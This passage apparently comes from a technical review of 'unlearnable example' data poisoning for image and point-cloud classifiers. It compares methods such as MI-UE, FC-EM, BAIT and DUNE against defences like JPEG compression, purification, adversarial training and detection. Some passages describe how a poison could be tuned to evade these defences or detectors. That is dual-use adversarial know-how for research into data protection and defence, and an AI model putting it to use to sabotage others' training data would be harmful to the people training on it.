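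The correction invalidates the paper's claim that AP comes closer to true unlearnability on stronger models. All three poisons now have ratios above 1 on the transformer (EM's was already 1.573), which would mean that none of them stops the network from learning. Yet EM lowered ViT-B's accuracy by more than 63 points in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The ratio does not reflect this loss, so it cannot replace accuracy, even where accuracy no longer separates the best methods.

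## What weakens or undoes the poisoning

Most of the accuracy losses above occurred when the victim started from random weights, trained only on poisoned data and used no defence. Changing any one of these conditions can restore much of the lost accuracy, sometimes without the victim intending to counter the poisoning.

### Clean data in the mix

Zhu and colleagues left part of ModelNet40 clean, poisoned the rest with FC-EM and trained a victim on the mixture.

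| Share of clean data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean objects | 0 | 98 | 492 | 984 | 1,969 | 3,937 | 6,890 | 9,843 |
| Clean test accuracy (%) | 27.67 | 65.24 | 75.73 | 79.42 | 82.29 | 85.62 | 87.07 | 90.70 |

With 98 clean objects, two or three per class, the victim regains 60% of the accuracy that the poison removed. Gradient sizes may explain why so few objects help this much. In the earlier two-class example, a perturbation that gives the correct class a lead of 7 leaves a gradient of only 0.0009 per example. A clean object has no perturbation to fit, so its gradient stays near 0.5 until the network learns something about its shape. With these values, the 98 clean objects contribute about 49 to the total gradient and the 9,745 poisoned ones about 9.

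The experiment lacks a control network trained on the clean objects alone. If 98 clean objects gave 50% accuracy, the poisoned objects would be adding 15 points and a scraper should keep them. If the clean objects gave 75%, the poisoned ones would still be lowering accuracy and should be discarded. When only 1% of the objects are clean, the poisoned objects seem more likely to help, because a network that starts from random weights can learn little from two or three examples per class. When 70% are clean, it is plausible that the poisoned objects do harm, since the 6,890 clean objects might well give more than 87.07% on their own. The Bayes-error experiment on CIFAR-10 included this control, and adding EM images to a clean half of the dataset raised accuracy by 1.35 points.

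The share of clean data within each class probably matters more than the share in the whole dataset. MI-UE lowered accuracy on one poisoned class of CIFAR-100 to 1%, even though the other 99 classes were clean. Someone who perturbs every photograph of their own face controls a whole class of a face-recognition dataset, so other people's clean photographs won't necessarily weaken the protection, though a few old, unperturbed photographs of the same face could.

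### Defences for images

Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on clean and MI-UE-poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, using a range of defences. The last column compares the clean and poisoned results under the same defence.

| Defence | Clean data (%) | MI-UE (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 9.95 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 91.95 | 17.39 | 74.6 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 89.77 | 31.79 | 58.0 |
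| Adversarial training, 6/255 | 87.54 | 45.55 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10 | 70.56 | 14.5 |
| JPEG compression | 82.71 | 81.35 | 1.4 |
| Diffusion purification (AVATAR) | 89.15 | 86.18 | 3.0 |
| Autoencoder purification (D-VAE) | 93.29 | 84.86 | 8.4 |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82 | 19.29 | 69.5 |
| Adversarial augmentation (UEraser) | 93.28 | 67.14 | 26.1 |

The last column shows how much of the poison's effect survives the defence, but not the scraper's whole loss of accuracy, because most defences also lower accuracy on clean data. JPEG compression removes nearly all of MI-UE's effect, but the scraper's network is still 13 points less accurate than an undefended network trained on clean pictures.

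Adversarial training works because the victim's worst-case search can cancel the perturbation, as explained for EntF. With a budget of 8/255, it almost completely undoes EM, NTGA, AR and TUE, each of which then lowers the victim's accuracy by at most one point. MI-UE still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points, more than EntF does in the same tests, although EntF was designed for this kind of victim. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a full recovery, because it seldom brings the worst-case loss close to zero. Recovery also depends heavily on the victim's budget. Raising it from 6/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on clean data but raises it by 25 points on MI-UE.

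### Compression and purification

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. At quality 10 out of 100, the standard brightness table uses a step of 80 for the block's average and 255 for the finest pattern. A perturbation that uses its whole budget of 8 on the finest pattern gives it a strength of about 53, which is less than half of 255 and so rounds to zero in a smooth block. If the perturbation instead brightens the whole block by 8, the block's average changes by 64, which is usually enough to move it by one step.

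Stronger compression removes more of the poison but also more of the image detail. Zhu and colleagues varied the compression quality from 6 (strongest) to 30. At quality 6, networks reached 78.52% accuracy when trained on clean data and 77.55% when trained on MI-UE. At quality 30, the gap was wider, with 88.17% for clean data and 84.99% for MI-UE, so more of the poison had survived. Accuracy on MI-UE was highest at quality 20, at 85.26%.

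Purification tries to restore the original picture before training. AVATAR adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into natural ones. D-VAE uses an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each picture, to separate the perturbation from the content. The restoration is imperfect, since AVATAR lowers accuracy on clean data by about five points. AVATAR also requires a diffusion model trained on suitable clean pictures, so a scraper who uses it relies indirectly on clean data.

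### Removing the linear shortcut

Orthogonal projection targets linear patterns. The victim trains a linear classifier on the perturbed images and takes its weight vectors, one for each class. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions, the victim replaces each image with

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x.$$

On CIFAR-10 this removes 10 of the image's 3,072 dimensions. It raises accuracy to 85.28% with TUE and 86.96% with GUE, but only to 19.29% with MI-UE. The MI-UE result is surprising because a linear network can fit 99.89% of the labels from MI-UE's noise alone.

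Separable noise can survive projection. Suppose the perturbations of class A are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and those of class B are their negatives. The weight vector $(1,1,1)$ classifies all six correctly. Projecting it out turns $(1,0,0)$ into $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$ and its negative into $(-2/3,1/3,1/3)$. The three vectors of each class now average to zero, so no linear classifier can separate the classes, but a small neural network can easily learn the six points. If all perturbations of class A had been $(1,1,1)$ and all those of class B $(-1,-1,-1)$, the projection would have erased them.

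TUE resembles the second case, because its discriminant makes the perturbations within a class nearly equal. MI-UE clusters deep features, and many different pixel patterns can produce the same features. This may be why MI-UE survives, though the tests don't establish this. The results also vary between teams. With AR, projection raised accuracy to 84.69% in these tests but only to 29.45% in those of Wang and colleagues, who developed DUNE.

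### Augmentation that raises the loss

Ordinary augmentation does not help against MI-UE. Accuracy stays between 10% and 11% when the victim cuts out patches (Cutout), pastes in patches of other pictures (CutMix) or averages pairs of pictures and their labels (Mixup). UEraser instead makes several versions of each training image, using random combinations of distortions, colour changes and channel swaps, and trains on the version with the highest loss. Versions that leave the shortcut intact have a low loss, so this favours versions that break it. After the early epochs, UEraser makes only one version per image to save time.

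UEraser raises accuracy to over 91% with EM, NTGA, AR and TUE, but only to 67.14% with MI-UE. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced its small set of alterations with up to 18 and its random draws with a learned policy. They first train a surrogate $f_w$ on the poisoned data until it relies on the shortcut. They then freeze it and adjust the policy $T_\theta$ to maximise

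$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big) - \lambda_1\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2 - \lambda_2\|T_\theta(x)-x\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two penalties, each weighted 0.1, keep the policy from raising the loss by destroying the picture. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy, in percent, with the learned policy, with random draws from the same alterations, and with UEraser.

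| Poison | Data used to learn the policy | Learned policy | Random draws | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | EM | 80.00 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| NTGA | NTGA | 85.88 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| NTGA | EM | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| AR | EM | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |

Learning the policy improves accuracy when the policy matches the poison but reduces it badly when it doesn't. On ResNet-50 the advantage disappears even with EM, where the learned policy reaches 83.09% accuracy and random draws reach 83.21%. UEraser does better than the learned policy on all six poisons in the paper's ResNet-18 tests, but its accuracy on clean data is lower, at 91.93% compared with 95.57%.

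Dang and colleagues argue that a policy learned on EM transfers to poisons that are linearly separable in a similar way. Their main example is AP, but they report the same accuracies for AP as for EM under both search methods (80.0% and 77.29%). This may be a copying error, and if so, their explanation has little support.

### Defences for point clouds

Zhu and colleagues tested FC-EM and competing methods against five defences, including RSMix, IF-Defense and TRADES, using PointNet on ModelNet40. RSMix replaces part of one point cloud with a piece of another without changing the piece's shape. IF-Defense reconstructs the object's surface from the poisoned points and moves the points to fit it. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stable predictions.

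| Defence | Clean data (%) | FC-EM (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.70 | 27.67 | 69.37 |
| Adversarial training | 82.62 | 49.59 | 78.97 |
| TRADES | 78.77 | 52.80 | 76.94 |
| Mixup | 89.95 | 65.32 | 76.05 |
| RSMix | 89.26 | 51.86 | 71.27 |
| IF-Defense | 87.12 | 75.73 | 75.81 |

Mixup recovers nearly 38 percentage points of accuracy against FC-EM on point clouds, although it does nothing against MI-UE on images. Averaging two images keeps every pixel in its place, so both perturbations survive at reduced strength. The points in a cloud have no fixed positions, so averaging a point on a chair with one on a table gives a point that may belong to neither surface. That would disrupt the small displacements FC-EM relies on.

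IF-Defense is even stronger. Without a defence, FC-EM lowers accuracy by 42 points more than AP does. With IF-Defense, the difference is 0.08 points, or two of the 2,468 test objects. Restoring the surface works particularly well against FC-EM's perturbations if many of the points have slid along it and bunched up, as the visibly uneven clouds suggest. The poison still does some harm, since accuracy remains 11 points below that of a network trained on clean data with the same defence.

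### Which defence should count

Because a scraper can try every defence and keep the best model, the data owner's protection is at most

$$A_{\text{clean}} - \max_d A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the accuracy of a network trained on the poisoned data with defence $d$. For MI-UE on CIFAR-10, the strongest defence in the tests is AVATAR, which leaves the owner with $94.45 - 86.18 = 8.3$ points of protection instead of 84.5. The other unlearnable examples do worse. SEM's victims reach 88.55% with their best defence, and those of EM, NTGA, AR, REM, GUE and TUE all exceed 90%.

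The maximum assumes that the scraper can tell which model is best. Poisoned validation data would mislead them, so they need some clean labelled examples, but not many. With 500 clean pictures, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 2.2 points, small enough to distinguish a model at 86% from one at 19%.

A saboteur can reasonably plan for an undefended victim, because someone who doesn't suspect poisoning has no reason to compress or purify the training data. Common augmentations won't protect the victim from MI-UE. The attack is likely to succeed at least until someone measures accuracy on clean data, after which the victim can discard the dataset or try the same defences a scraper would. But even an unsuspecting victim may weaken the poison through ordinary practice, such as mixing in other data or starting from a pretrained network.

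### Starting from a pretrained network

Li and colleagues, who developed the BAIT method, took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained all its layers on poisoned CIFAR-10, and compared the result with training from random weights.

| Perturbation | Random weights (%) | Pretrained weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 |
| TUE | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| EM | 16.42 | 61.82 |
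| Synthetic linearly separable noise | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

A pretrained network already has features that help to recognise animals and vehicles, so the perturbation is no longer the only easy way to fit the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the poisoning became effective again. The weight changes also support this explanation. The weights of a randomly initialised network changed much less when it was trained on EM's images than on clean ones, while those of a pretrained network changed about as much on both.

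The protection from pretraining varies by model and dataset. GUE leaves a pretrained ResNet-18 at 23.17% accuracy but a pretrained ResNet-50 at 71.42%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, TUE still lowers a pretrained ResNet-18 from 90.96% to 41.15%. ImageNet's features may help less with digits than with animals. The tests did not include MI-UE or FC-EM. The most similar method tested is TUE, which clusters the noise by class, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers a pretrained victim's accuracy by only 1.4 points.

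Computing the perturbations on a pretrained surrogate doesn't solve the problem. It lowers accuracy under EM only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT changes the objective instead. It gives each class $i$ a shared perturbation $\delta^i$ and trains the surrogate on images with their own class's perturbation and label. It then adjusts the perturbations by adding each one to images of other classes:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big),\qquad j\neq i.$$

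The "dog" perturbation is optimised so that a picture of a cat carrying it is classified as "dog". To do this, it must be strong enough to override the features that the pretrained network detects in the picture. In the released data, each picture carries the perturbation of its own class, and the victim learns to rely on it. During the optimisation, the wrong class is first the most likely one according to the surrogate's output, then a random one, and finally the least likely. Accuracy is 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

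Strong JPEG compression undoes most of BAIT's effect. A pretrained victim model reaches only 27.48% accuracy at JPEG quality 20, but 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% on clean data. Li and colleagues consider quality 10 an unfair test because it damages the images too much, but a scraper who mainly wants accuracy could accept the damage. The published tests omit orthogonal projection, which should work well against a pattern shared by a whole class.

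### Frozen early layers

Many practitioners freeze part of a pretrained network and train the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that poisoning did less damage when they froze the early layers than when they froze the late ones. With AR noise on CIFAR-10, freezing the last two of a ResNet-18's four blocks of layers gave an accuracy of 12.41%, even lower than in a network trained from random weights. Freezing the first two gave 79.27%, compared with 90.54% on clean data. With EM, accuracy was 43.15% with the last two blocks frozen and 64.93% with the first two frozen.

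The proposed explanation is that the early layers filter out much of the perturbation. In the first two blocks of a pretrained network with frozen early layers, the features of a clean image and its perturbed version had a cosine similarity above 0.98. The perturbations also have relatively more energy in fine patterns than natural images do, and the early layers of a pretrained network respond mostly to coarser patterns.

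The high similarity also has a simpler explanation. A network that trains on poisoned data can develop early filters that amplify the noise, but frozen layers don't change during this training. Freezing early layers with random weights would show whether the filtering depends on pretraining or only on the layers staying fixed. A further experiment supports a role for pretraining. The researchers attached extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining to make those layers represent the class more clearly. Accuracy with EM rose from 66.47% to 80.57% as the weight of this extra loss increased.

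Their remedy, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), alternates between a surrogate and the perturbations as EM does, but adds a term to the surrogate's loss:

$$\big\|\text{Gram}\big(g_s(x+\delta)\big)-\text{Gram}\big(g_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|_F^2.$$

Here $g_s$ is the early part of the surrogate and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the early part of a frozen reference network. A Gram matrix measures how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together, regardless of where in the image this happens. The term therefore pushes the perturbed image toward the texture of a natural one in the early layers.

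When a classifier is pretrained on ImageNet and its early layers are frozen, SSC lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% for the best rival method and 65.19% for EM. With the strongest version of the special pretraining, accuracy under SSC rises to 55.29%. The comparison did not include BAIT, so it is unclear which method an owner should prefer.

The printed algorithm for SSC doesn't quite match its description. It uses the Gram term only when updating the surrogate's weights, and updates the perturbations using cross-entropy alone. Any camouflage must therefore come indirectly, from a surrogate whose early layers resemble the reference. The algorithm also restores the surrogate's old weights after every batch, so as printed the surrogate never gets more than a few steps from its starting point. Both details are worth checking in the code when reproducing SSC.

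### Adding a colour shift

DUNE's two perturbations, a fine pattern within 8/255 and a colour shift shared within each class, survive different defences. The JPEG example above suggests that the colour shift helps because rounding erases weak fine patterns but often preserves a change in a block's average.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without the ensemble of surrogates that the full method uses. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

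| Perturbation | JPEG compression | Conversion to grey |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern only | 80.66 | 18.68 |
| Colour shift only | 47.25 | 70.93 |
| Both | 42.54 | 17.99 |

The combination does slightly better than its stronger part in each column. In the main tests, the full method left accuracy at 28.88% under JPEG compression, 24.96% under adversarial training and 12.81% under orthogonal projection. The best single defence was ECLIPSE, another diffusion method, with accuracy at 57.49%.

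A scraper can also combine defences. Normalising each picture's colour channels removes most of a uniform shift, and JPEG compression then removes the fine pattern. Together they raised accuracy under DUNE to 67.97%. With the same combination, accuracy under six other poisons reached between 79.2% and 81.9%, at least 11 points higher than under DUNE.

Part of this robustness comes from the colour shift's larger budget. The size of the shift depends on three measures of visual similarity, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). The loss penalises PSNR only when it falls below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, about three times the usual limit. The other two measures may keep the shift smaller in practice. Testing MI-UE or EM with the same extra allowance would show how much of DUNE's advantage comes from its design.

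### Detecting the poison

A scraper who can't undo the poison may still want to detect it. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier detector by Zhu, Yu and Gao that uses simple networks to flag suspicious datasets by their linear separability. In the earlier measurements, a linear model fitted about 48% of the labels on clean CIFAR-10 but nearly all on MI-UE's images. An alarm threshold of 60% would catch seven of the nine poisons measured there and miss AP and AR.

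The right threshold depends on the dataset. Linear models classify handwritten digits very well even without poisoning, so a high score alone is weak evidence of poisoning. The scraper needs some idea of how well a linear model would do on clean data, for example from a small trusted sample of similar data.

For images, the collision loss adds little to the risk that class separation makes the poison easier to find, because the images of EM and TUE are already about as easy to separate. AP does nearly as much damage to a ResNet-18 as MI-UE, but its images are much closer to clean data in how well a linear model can separate them. A strong poison therefore doesn't need high separability, and a poisoner could add a term to the collision loss that penalises separability at the pixel level. Nobody has shown how much this would weaken the poison.

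For point clouds, the test must ignore the order of the points. Unusually fast training can also suggest poisoning. Dang and colleagues point out that UEraser and the compression defence both use an unusually low training loss as a sign of poison. By the same reasoning, the near-perfect validation accuracy that models trained on FC-EM's poisoned data reach within a few epochs is also a warning sign, since a PointNet trained on clean data reaches only 90.70% on the test set after full training.

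The neighbour filter that detected single-target collisions does not work here, because the class-wise loss surrounds each example with others of its own class. As the poison clusters the features more tightly, the filter flags fewer examples.
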